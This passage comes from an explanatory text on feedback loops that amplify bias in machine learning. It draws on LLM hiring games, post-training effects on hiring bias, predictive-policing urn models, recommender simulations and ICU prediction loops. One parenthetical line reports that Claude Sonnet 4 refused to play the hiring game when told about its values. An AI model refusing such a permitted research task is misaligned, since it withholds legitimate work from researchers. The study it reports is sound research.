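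The third experiment compared beam search and sampling as ways of generating text with GPT-2, a small language model. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, tended to produce strings of quotation marks, and the average number per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds. With sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Beam search exceeded the bound, which doesn't apply to it because it doesn't meet the condition on faithfulness. Toxicity fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent with beam search, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data and the loop widened that gap too. Training the model until it nearly memorised its data cut the final average number of quotation marks to 0.8, but made the text less coherent and increased copying.

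The majority-vote experiments of 2025 and 2026 differ from this setup in ways that make the loop less stable. They usually add no human labels, so *m* is 0 and the bound sets no limit. They also sample answers, but majority voting removes the protection that sampling provides. If a model labels each picture "nurse" with a probability of two-thirds, a majority vote over ten samples per picture, with ties split evenly, would label about 86 per cent of the pictures "nurse", and a vote over 64 samples would give nearly all of them that label. Besides copying labels, reinforcement learning strengthens any output that earns a reward, including a stock answer that was in nobody's training data.

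## Hiring and judgement experiments: how early successes become stereotypes

False labels can mislead a model that labels its own training data, but an employer can form a false belief about a group even if every report she gets is true. Psychologists demonstrated this by having people play a simple game, and computer scientists later gave a version of it to language models. The players get feedback only on the choices they make, just as a bank learns only about the applicants it accepts. The groups in the game are fictional, equally common and equally capable, so neither an old prejudice nor a real difference between groups can explain what the players come to believe.

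### Forty rounds in Toma City

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, asked online participants to run a small business in a made-up city whose residents belonged to four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, the participant picked one person from a new set to help with the business. If that person helped, the participant earned one point, worth one cent. In the main version, members of every group helped 90 per cent of the time. The participants didn't know this, and they saw results only for the people they picked.

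The researchers also simulated a player that uses *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. The player counts each group's successes and failures. In every round, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each group, based on that group's record, and picks the group with the highest draw. Suppose the player happens to start with the Rekus, they keep helping, and it hasn't yet tried any other group. The table shows its estimate of their success rate and the chance that it picks them again.

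| Successes so far | Estimated success rate of Rekus | Chance of picking a Reku next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 79% |

If the first Reku had failed to help, the estimate would have dropped to 33 per cent and the chance of picking another Reku to 10 per cent.

All the reports in this example are true, and after ten successes the player is nearly right about the Rekus. It still wrongly expects the other three groups to help only half the time, because that was its starting guess and it has collected no evidence that could correct it.

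People did much the same. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 participants, those who picked for themselves estimated on average that their top group would help 84 times out of 100 and their bottom group 52 times. Participants who met people at random estimated 90 and 68, a difference that arose partly because chance gave the groups slightly different records and the researchers ranked each participant's groups before averaging. Picking for oneself therefore widened the gap from 22 points to 32. In the first experiment, with about 50 people in each of these conditions, the gap widened from 17 points to 44. The larger experiment is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

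Other participants made no choices and instead watched a replay of someone else's choices and results. Their estimates ranged from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider gap than among the people who had made the choices. So the one-sided record was enough to produce the belief, without any sense of being in control. A model that a company trains on its managers' past hires also learns from a record shaped by other people's choices.

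When the groups did differ, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, participants tended to find the best group and estimated the rates more accurately. The false beliefs were most likely when all the groups were good, because an early success gave participants little reason to try the other groups.

### From one good custodian to a stereotype

Someone who gives an estimate of 52 out of 100 for a group they have hardly met may simply not know. A later version of the game gives better evidence of a stereotype, because the researchers also asked participants what the groups were like. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske had participants recommend people for 40 vacancies in 20 real occupations. People commonly see some of these jobs as calling for both competence and warmth (doctors), some mainly for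 competence (lawyers), some mainly for warmth (childcare aides), and some for little of either (janitors). Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, and participants learned the result of each recommendation immediately.

Participants generalised from one job to similar ones. Once a Reku had done well as a custodian, they recommended Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers too, without having seen a Reku in either job. One participant mostly put Aimas in jobs like doctor and afterwards rated them warm and competent. The same participant rated Tufas, mostly put in jobs like lawyer, competent but cold; Wekis, mostly in jobs like childcare aide, warm but incompetent; and Rekus, mostly in jobs like janitor, neither warm nor competent. So a group can do well in the jobs it gets and still be seen as incompetent, because people judge it by the kind of jobs it holds.

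That participant was an especially clear case, and Bai and colleagues report a lot of variation between people. But across the 1,310 participants, the recommendations people made themselves spread the groups less evenly over the jobs than the random recommendations that others watched. People who made their own recommendations also rated the groups as more different from each other than those who watched did.

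If people form these stereotypes because they see a disadvantage in trying an unfamiliar group, reducing that disadvantage should help. A follow-up with 807 participants tested a bonus for variety, a lower success rate for everyone, and travel restrictions that made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. The lower success rate encourages exploration because participants whose choices keep failing have a reason to try someone else. All three changes made recommendations more varied, by 67 to 84 per cent of the original gap between people's own recommendations and random ones. Ratings of the groups also became more alike, though this effect was weaker.

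The participants were online workers in the United States, and few people who hire for a living decide within seconds or learn the result immediately. Bai and colleagues say the mechanism still needs testing on real managers.

### Language models as hiring managers

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave the hiring game to models from six developers. Each model played 30 games with each style of prompt. After every hire, a message reported whether the person had been a good fit.

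The model's weights don't change during this experiment. The record of earlier hires exists only as text in the conversation, which the model processes again before each decision. A new game starts without this record, so the feedback loop runs entirely within one conversation.

Wu and colleagues measured the result with a *stratification index*. For each group, they took the shares of its hires that went to the four types of job and calculated the entropy of those shares. Entropy is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over four types and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is then:

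2 − average entropy of the four groups

An index of 0 means every group's hires are spread evenly across the types of job, and 2 means each group gets only one type. Random assignment gives an index of 0.25, because a group with about ten hires is seldom spread perfectly evenly.

| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
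| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If each group got most of its jobs in one type, with the rest spread evenly across the others, an index of 0.84 would mean that about three-quarters of its jobs were in the main type, and an index of 1.39 would mean about nine-tenths.

Newer and larger models scored higher on the stratification index than older and smaller ones from the same family. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, which hired about as evenly as chance. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias, also tended to stratify more in the game. BBQ scores answers to separate prompts, so it can't detect a bias that builds up over 40 decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models make more use of past results.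 Ignoring those results would keep a model from forming stereotypes based on them, but also from learning anything useful. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

### Whether the bias is new

If a model picked up an association with a name like "Tufa" before the game, it should give Tufas the same kind of job in every game. If the bias comes from early luck, Tufas should be doctors in one game and janitors in another. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across games, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of jobs every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which suggests that the biases formed during the game.

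The researchers also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again stratified heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52, but the variation between games was only 0.14 to 0.30. Here the models seem mostly to have perpetuated stereotypes from their training, rather than creating a new bias as they did with the invented groups.

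The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly, because its variation between games was only 0.30, the lowest of any model with the invented groups. It may also have associated some of the names with certain jobs from the start. Wu and colleagues checked for this by having the models fill 400 single vacancies without any history, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23. Random assignment of 400 jobs among equally popular groups would score only about 0.02. All the models scored below 0.25, which the researchers took as a sign that they had no prior associations, but 0.25 is the score for random assignment of 40 jobs, and larger samples split more evenly. This doesn't undermine the result for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.04 on the check and 0.60 for variation between games.

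### What reduces it

Asking a model to reason before each answer lowered the index for most of the leading models, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes outputs more random, also had little effect. At a temperature of 1.5, the index did not clearly change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, and it fell only to 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B.

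Some models hired more evenly when success was rarer. When only 10 per cent of hires succeeded, GPT-4o hired about as evenly as random assignment would. But the researchers then gave each job a more realistic success rate, from 6 to 87 per cent, based on GPT-4o's own estimates of how many people could do it. The index went back up to 0.82, or 0.60 with reasoning.

More information about the applicants also helped. Wu and colleagues gave each person's age and education in a version about resettling refugees, and the index fell by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered it by 0.42. Both kinds of detail give a model something other than ethnicity to explain a success or failure, but the models evidently treated age and education as better explanations. With age and education included, most models came close to random assignment, while the index for Gemini and Claude stayed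 around 0.6.

Appeals to fairness had mixed results. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions", describing the city as one that values diversity, and telling the model that it valued equality and fairness. Each worked for some models, but none worked nearly as well as paying for diversity. (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when told about its values.)

The diversity payment was a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model has already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa in a medical job earns a bonus of 1, the second 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. With ten vacancies of each type, a model that always hires the same group for the same type collects about 12 bonus points over the game, while one that spreads its hires as evenly as possible collects about 27. This difference is large because a player can expect only 36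 points from successful hires. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini, with and without reasoning, scored below both random assignment and people offered the same bonus.

Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that models respond better to a concrete objective than to a general value. But the bonus also changes which choices earn the most, so a model could spread its hires evenly and still predict that Wekis will make poor doctors.

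The bonus lowered the success rate when the researchers secretly made each group suited to one type of job, because it penalised correct choices. An employer who doesn't know whether the groups differ therefore doesn't know whether the bonus will help.

### A mistake that costs the employer nothing

In the original game, a player can expect 36 successes out of 40 whether it hires one group for every job, gives each group its own type of job or hires at random. The instructions are to earn as many points as possible, and by that standard stratifying the groups isn't a mistake. It is also reasonable for a player who doesn't know the odds. If a group has succeeded in nine jobs out of ten, switching to another group can gain at most one extra success in ten and might lose several.

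The belief is still false, and it harms applicants. A Weki who would make a good doctor has no chance of becoming one if the employer hires only Aimas for medical jobs. Even if the groups get equal numbers of jobs, one may get all the badly paid ones. The Aimas hired do well, so the employer has no reason to notice the mistake and would keep the policy if it looked only at the success rate.

In another version, Wu and colleagues made the chance of success depend on which group the employer chose for each job. Each group had a 90 per cent chance of success in one type of job and 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the others. After 40 hires, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each type of job. The models were right 26.3 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and did no better after 80 hires. The researchers conclude that the models explore badly, but the test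 is very hard for any player. Even one who tried all 16 combinations of group and job type equally would see each only two or three times in 40 hires and five times in 80, which is too few to tell 90 per cent from 75 reliably.

The possible gain was also small, since choosing the best group every time would produce 36 successes in 40 hires, compared with 33 for choosing at random. An employer could easily lose more than it gained by exploring over 40 hires, but would have plenty of time to benefit over 40,000.

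The harm to a group also depends on how many employers share a record. Early luck sends Tufas into medicine in one game and into cleaning in another, so if thousands of employers each used a model in separate conversations, many of these biases would cancel out across the labour market. They wouldn't cancel if one system with a persistent memory made all the decisions, because its first few hires could affect everyone who applied later.

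### People who take a model's advice

Employers often have a person review a model's choices, but this can correct the model's bias only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the model. An experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that reviewers often aren't. Participants showed little bias when they selected candidates without help. When a model recommended candidates, their choices mirrored its bias, and when the bias was severe they followed the recommendations around 90 per cent of the time. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious bias, showed 13 per cent less bias.

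The experiment measured only the model's influence on the reviewers. The loop would close if the employer trained the next model on the reviewers' choices. Those choices would then look like independent support for the model's recommendations, even though the reviewers had mostly copied them.

### What post-training does to social bias

The hiring game doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't show whether training makes a model more biased. To study that, researchers compare a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, with the version its developer releases after *post-training*. Post-training usually includes *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on human preferences and often RLVR.

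Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on made-up candidates for 177 occupations. Each profile stated the candidate's qualifications, gender, race and disability status. Ten pairs of models allowed a direct comparison of the same model before and after post-training. The next table compares the effect sizes implied by the study's figures for these pairs with its estimates for human employers, which come from earlier experiments with fictitious applications.

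| Comparison of equally qualified candidates | Base models | After post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | +2.6% | +13.5% | +4% |
| Black relative to white candidates | +1.9% | +10.0% | −32% |
| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8.4% | −41% |

Post-training therefore increased all three effects, but two of them favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. All three biases got worse for anyone who wants identical candidates treated identically, but the second row will reassure those who mainly worry about models copying employers' racism. The results are only roughly comparable with those from experiments on real employers, which usually signal race through a name, whereas these profiles stated it outright. A model might well respond differently when a profile draws attention to race.

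The base models also gave almost no weight to qualifications. Their choices were close to random, which keeps every effect small. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, the advantage for women by 5 and the penalty for disability by 2.5. Disabled applicants' chances still fell, but the penalty grew less than the weight on qualifications, which suggests that much of the increase came from models learning to respond to what is in an application at all.

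To find out why disability fared worse, Wang and colleagues also examined Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully public. In the safety-related part of its post-training data, examples that argue for a group's equality were 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 per cent rarer than for race. This shortage could plausibly explain the result, but the evidence comes from one model family, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by retraining with the missing examples added.

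Age bias also increased after post-training. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between two applicants for an interview, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than their base versions to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

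The models also agreed with each other much more after post-training, largely because they had all become better at recognising relevant skills and degrees. As a result, the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. This share varied by demographic group from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent, mainly because of age. Unlike the stereotypes from the hiring game, which differ from one conversation to the next, a bias that most models share won't cancel out when employers use different models.

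Other research gives post-training a smaller role. Itzhak and colleagues, cited by Bone and colleagues, found that pretraining contributes most to a model's biases, followed by instruction training. Audits of hiring decisions have also produced conflicting results on whether language models favour men or women. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass tests of explicit bias and still have implicit biases. Post-training could therefore improve a model's answers to questions about stereotypes without making its decisions fairer.

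None of these comparisons shows whether RLVR raises or lowers social bias, because they treat post-training as a single step. The closest evidence comes from Bone and colleagues, who tested intermediate versions of Olmo and traced the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning. In that family of models, imitation seems to have introduced the bias before any reward could reinforce it. The same stage brought the biggest improvement in choosing qualified applicants, so a developer who skipped it to avoid the bias would also lose most of what makes the model useful for hiring.

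## Simulations with police, recommendation and hospital data

In the hiring games, the researchers knew that every group was equally capable because they had set the games up that way. Nobody knows the true crime rate in a real city. If police record more crime in a district after sending more patrols there, crime may have risen, or the patrols may have found crime that used to go unrecorded. In a simulation, researchers set or estimate the true rate, let a model's predictions guide decisions, and check whether the predictions stay close to that rate. But they have to assume how police officers, customers or doctors respond to the model, and the results can depend heavily on those assumptions.

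### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because a health survey gave them an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They built a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated use was roughly even across the city and across racial groups, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and on low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

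Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake research, assumes that each recorded crime temporarily raises the chance of another in the same place. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Had police followed its forecasts for 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

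So far the algorithm has only copied an imbalance in the records, so there is no loop. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime rates between the targeted squares and the rest then grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The simulation can't show how far this amplification would go, because the extra crimes were a fixed percentage of the real ones, so no square's record could grow by more than a fifth.

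Lum answered critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some had objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Others pointed out that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because an independent estimate of it existed, and Lum argued that any model trained on unrepresentative police records would have the same problem. The choice still affects how far the result extends to other crimes, because drug use seldom has a victim who calls the police, so records of it depend more on patrols than records of burglary do.

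### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model with one officer and two districts, A and B, to find out where such a loop ends. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. The officer isn't prejudiced and finds crime in each district at its true rate.

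Suppose each district starts with one recorded crime. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Records in A | Records in B | Chance of a patrol in A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | Patrol in A finds a crime |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Patrol in A finds a crime |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | Patrol in A finds nothing |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | Patrol in B finds a crime |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | |

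If the two districts have the same crime rate, this is Pólya's urn again, but slower because on some days the officer finds nothing. With one record each at the start, A's share of the patrols is equally likely to settle at any level from 0 to 100 per cent. A longer history keeps the share closer to where it began. With 20 records for A and 80 for B at the start, A will probably end up with between 13 and 28 per cent of the patrols. The loop perpetuates the old imbalance, and the police never learn that the districts have the same crime rate, as they would if the officer chose a district each morning by tossing a coin.

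Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100 per cent, whatever the starting records. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52 per cent of them to B.

The proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. If both districts start with 10 records and random variation is ignored, B gets two-thirds of the patrols only when the urn holds about 30,000 records. The takeover is faster if old crimes drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, which trains on a recent window. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, they therefore gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. One district had 609 recorded drug incidents and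 an estimated 3.69 actual incidents a day, and the other had 379 recorded and an estimated 2.82 a day. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving almost all of them.

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share of them where patrols are more frequent. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes they find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, the remaining records from A and B are in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal, but the police have discarded 82 per cent of the crimes they found. With unequal rates, the new records have the same ratio as the crime rates, so the urn settles at the right mixture. Giving each crime a weight that falls as patrols become more frequent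 has the same effect without discarding anything. Neither version works for a district that gets no patrols.

The correction also works when applied outside a forecasting program, by filtering the data the program receives. In 300 simulated years of PredPol on the Oakland data, the uncorrected forecasts varied greatly from run to run. With the correction, they fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still noisy.

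### When residents report crime too

Patrols are only one source of police records. Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. They have the same role as the stable signal in Hardt's theory of retraining, the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for where the urn settles when it contains both kinds of record. For the two Oakland districts, it gives these results if residents report crime at its true rate:

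| Weight of residents' reports | Share of patrols in the busier district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% (the correct share) |

Reports reduce the error without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but the size of the reduction seems more important. Patrols no longer all end up in one area once reports have any weight, and when reports have half the weight, the error is 3 percentage points instead of 43. PredPol's algorithm did less well than the urn model and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in its data. To correct the remaining error, the police should discard only crimes that officers found from the data and keep all the reports, because patrols don't inflate the number of reports.

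All this assumes that people in every district are equally likely to report crime. If they aren't, the reports themselves are biased, and the correction doesn't remove that bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá and used survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. Models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people report less. The simulation had no feedback from patrols, so the bias came entirely from the reports.

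### Equal crime, and every patrol in one district

In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights compared ways of using crime records to allocate police patrols. In its main example, two invented districts have the same amount of crime, but one starts with 20 per cent of the patrols and the other with 80 per cent. When the simulated police allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80, as the urn model predicts. When they used naive Bayes, a simple machine learning classifier, the district that started with 80 per cent had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

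FRA then started both districts with equal crime and equal patrols. Naive Bayes still ended up sending all the patrols to one district, and each district received them in five of ten runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. So with equal true crime rates, a proportional rule perpetuated a gap between the districts, while a classifier widened an existing gap and created one where none had existed. FRA attributes this to machine learning models overreacting to small differences, including chance ones. Logistic regression, the method behind the bank's classifier in earlier examples, behaved the same way.

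Most of the patrols could even go to the district with less crime. This could happen if the true crime rates were close and people in that district reported crime more than twice as often as people in the other. Without any reports, that district could get all the patrols if its crime was easier to see, as street dealing is easier to see than fraud.

A larger simulation used 25 neighbourhoods and an earthquake model like PredPol's. Most patrols went to the few neighbourhoods that ranked highest. True crime was the same everywhere, but five neighbourhoods started with records 50 per cent higher than the rest. After a year, the model's estimates for those five had risen and its estimates for the others had fallen. Even when the records started out accurate, the model came to overestimate crime in whichever neighbourhoods ranked highest. This may be why the agency found that cleaning up historical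 data did little by itself. Limiting how extreme the predictions could become worked better.

The agency simulated fully automatic police forces in invented cities. The simulations had no commander who could notice a district without police, and the agency says that real police would question the forecasts. It also assumed that a visit makes police five times as likely to detect a crime.

Simulation results also depend heavily on how many places the police are assumed to be able to patrol. In a simulation by Chapman and colleagues, hot spots formed within 48 days even though crime had been scattered at random. The simulated police always went to the ten highest-ranked areas. Chapman and colleagues blamed the model for the hot spots, but Semsar and colleagues point out that ten areas would have received all the patrols even if the model had rated every area the same. When Chapman and colleagues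 removed the feedback, no hot spots formed.

Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore over 300 days to compare predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find areas with a lot of recorded crime. Both developed bias through feedback. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the direction of the bias also differed from Oakland's. When they trained PredPol's algorithm and a simple hot-spot method on all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, both tended to send more officers to White neighbourhoods. A loop strengthens whatever imbalance the records contain, so a result for one type of crime in one city can't be used to predict who will be over-policed in another.

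Patrols therefore all end up in one place only if police learn about crime almost entirely from their own patrols, or allocate patrols by a rule that gives the district with the most recorded crime more than its proportional share. Smaller distortions remain when researchers relax these assumptions, and differences in how readily people report crime cause bias even without a feedback loop.

### Five places where a decision feeds back

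Patrols determine which crimes enter the records. Other decisions change people, or change who turns up to be judged, and the resulting loops can behave quite differently. Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the part of the process that a decision changes, and link each type to the bias it can affect. *Representation bias* means the data don't reflect the population. *Historical bias* means the data are accurate but record an inequality that earlier unfair treatment produced. *Measurement bias* means a recorded feature or outcome misstates what it is supposed to measure, and does so more for some groups than others.

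| Type of loop | What a lender's decision changes | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies next time | Representation |
| Individual | A person's real ability to repay | Historical |
| Feature | The credit score that stands for this ability | Measurement |
| Outcome | Whether this loan is repaid, for example through the interest rate | Measurement |
| Model | Which loans enter the training data | Representation |

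A simulated platform with 1,000 users in two groups decides whether to recommend a certain video. To show how the types of feedback loop differ, the simulation runs each one separately.

With the sampling loop, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. Group 2, which was less interested in the video on average, shrank from 504 users to 89. With the individual loop, users became more interested if they got the recommendation and less interested if they didn't, until the groups reached opposite extremes. With the outcome loop, a recommendation changed the chance of a click by 20 per cent without changing anyone's interest. The model learned to predict the clicks, and its estimates of interest ended up about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

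The feature loop reduced bias. Both groups were equally interested, but group 2's recorded history understated its interest by 0.2. The recommendations didn't distort the clicks, so each new click reflected what people liked and made the history more accurate. After 50,000 steps, the error had almost vanished.

The model loop also reduced bias in the end, but while the platform's predictions for group 1 soon became accurate, those for group 2 stayed poor for a long time. The platform learned only from users to whom it had recommended the video, so its predictions for group 2 improved only because random errors in the histories occasionally made someone in that group look interested enough to get the recommendation. These errors acted as a small amount of accidental exploration, and without them its predictions for group 2 might never have improved.

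Pagan and colleagues chose the starting values to illustrate their categories, so the sizes of these effects don't indicate how large they would be on real platforms. Real systems can also contain several loops at once, which may counteract each other.

### Recommendations and variety

Other simulations test whether recommendations narrow people's choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives 100 simulated users fixed tastes, so that each recommender can be compared with an ideal one based on those tastes. It measures how much users' choices overlap. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

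In one simulation, when a recommender was trained only once, the choices of similar users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. When it was retrained after every round on the choices it had influenced, the overlap kept growing beyond that level, and users didn't get more enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment generally had choices that overlapped most with those of their nearest neighbour. An early test suggested that giving less weight to choices the recommender had influenced could make users better off and their choices less alike.

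List position strongly influenced these users. They chose the item in tenth place over the item in first only if it appealed to them more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues report that other versions of this rule gave similar results, but they always assumed that tastes stay fixed and that nobody chooses the same item twice, although people often play the same song many times.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used real purchase data and reported that the loop made each Amazon customer's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on fewer popular items. A few months later, they revised the finding about individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). That study used records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, and varied how often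 the simulated users followed recommendations.

When the researchers held constant the rate at which people followed recommendations, the variety of purchases fell over time with every recommender and in both datasets. Yet at the end of a simulation, people who had followed more recommendations could have more varied purchases than people who had followed fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone starts out buying from 20 categories, and that light users of recommendations end up with 12 and heavy users with 15. Someone who compared only the final numbers could conclude that recommendations increase variety, although it fell in both groups.

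The revision corrects the earlier reading, but it doesn't establish that recommenders caused the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues found that how often users followed recommendations mostly affected the level of variety and had little effect on how it changed over time. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80 per cent of the items they considered were either popular with everyone or already among their own favourites. That rule creates a feedback loop that could narrow users' choices without any recommender. The effect on overall demand also varied between recommenders and between shopping and music, though popular items often became more dominant.

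### Doctors who believe a false alarm

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions of death using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In the simulation, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The next version of the model learns from that death. Wrongly predicting that a patient will survive doesn't change the outcome, because that patient would die even with treatment.

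About 10 per cent of the real patients died. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 would die with ordinary care, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors always follow the model and withdraw treatment, those 180 die too, and recorded mortality rises from 10 to 28 per cent. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and a real hospital would surely notice if its death rate nearly tripled. The effect would be harder to spot if doctors withdrew treatment from only a few of these patients.

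In the simulation, the share of survivors who the model wrongly predicted would die kept rising as the researchers updated it. They had tried to prevent this by resetting the model's cut-off after each update to keep false alarms at 20 per cent. But they set the cut-off using records that already listed some survivors as dead, so some false alarms counted as correct. The AUC stayed about the same, so a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example.

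The feedback loop also made updating the model counterproductive, contrary to the usual advice. A model that learned from each new year's patients did worse than one left unchanged since 1997, although it did much better when the records were clean. An earlier study had recommended retraining on the latest year alone because this adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system, but it was among the worst methods here. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage because those records predated the model's use.

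Doctors who sometimes trusted their own judgement over the model's also slowed the feedback loop. Adam and colleagues tested levels of trust in the model from 50 to 100 per cent, and false alarms increased less when trust was lower. They also let trust fall as the model's errors increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose errors fell on the old data used to judge it while its performance on new patients got worse.

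Exploration can help a lender but is harder to justify in intensive care. Adam and colleagues think doctors would lose confidence in a model that randomly gave similar patients different predictions. They tested ways of discarding suspect records instead. Discarding only the least confident predictions worked worse than discarding recorded deaths at random. The best method was to leave out every new patient the model had predicted would die, which worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false deaths. Its success may be partly specific to this hospital's data, because leaving out those patients improved the AUC even without a loop.

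## Studies of systems in use: policing, hospitals and hiring

Researchers who study a system in use can observe how people respond to the model, whereas in a simulation they have to assume those responses. But they don't know what would have happened without the model.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 30 of a group of 100 applicants will default. The bank charges everyone in the group extra interest, and 30 of them default. Perhaps those 30 would have defaulted on ordinary terms too, in which case the model was right. Or perhaps only 20 would have, and the extra interest caused the other 10 defaults. The bank's records would look the same either way. Records of more loans at the higher rate wouldn't help, because they don't show how the same borrowers would have coped with the lower one.

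### Separating a correct prediction from a self-fulfilled one

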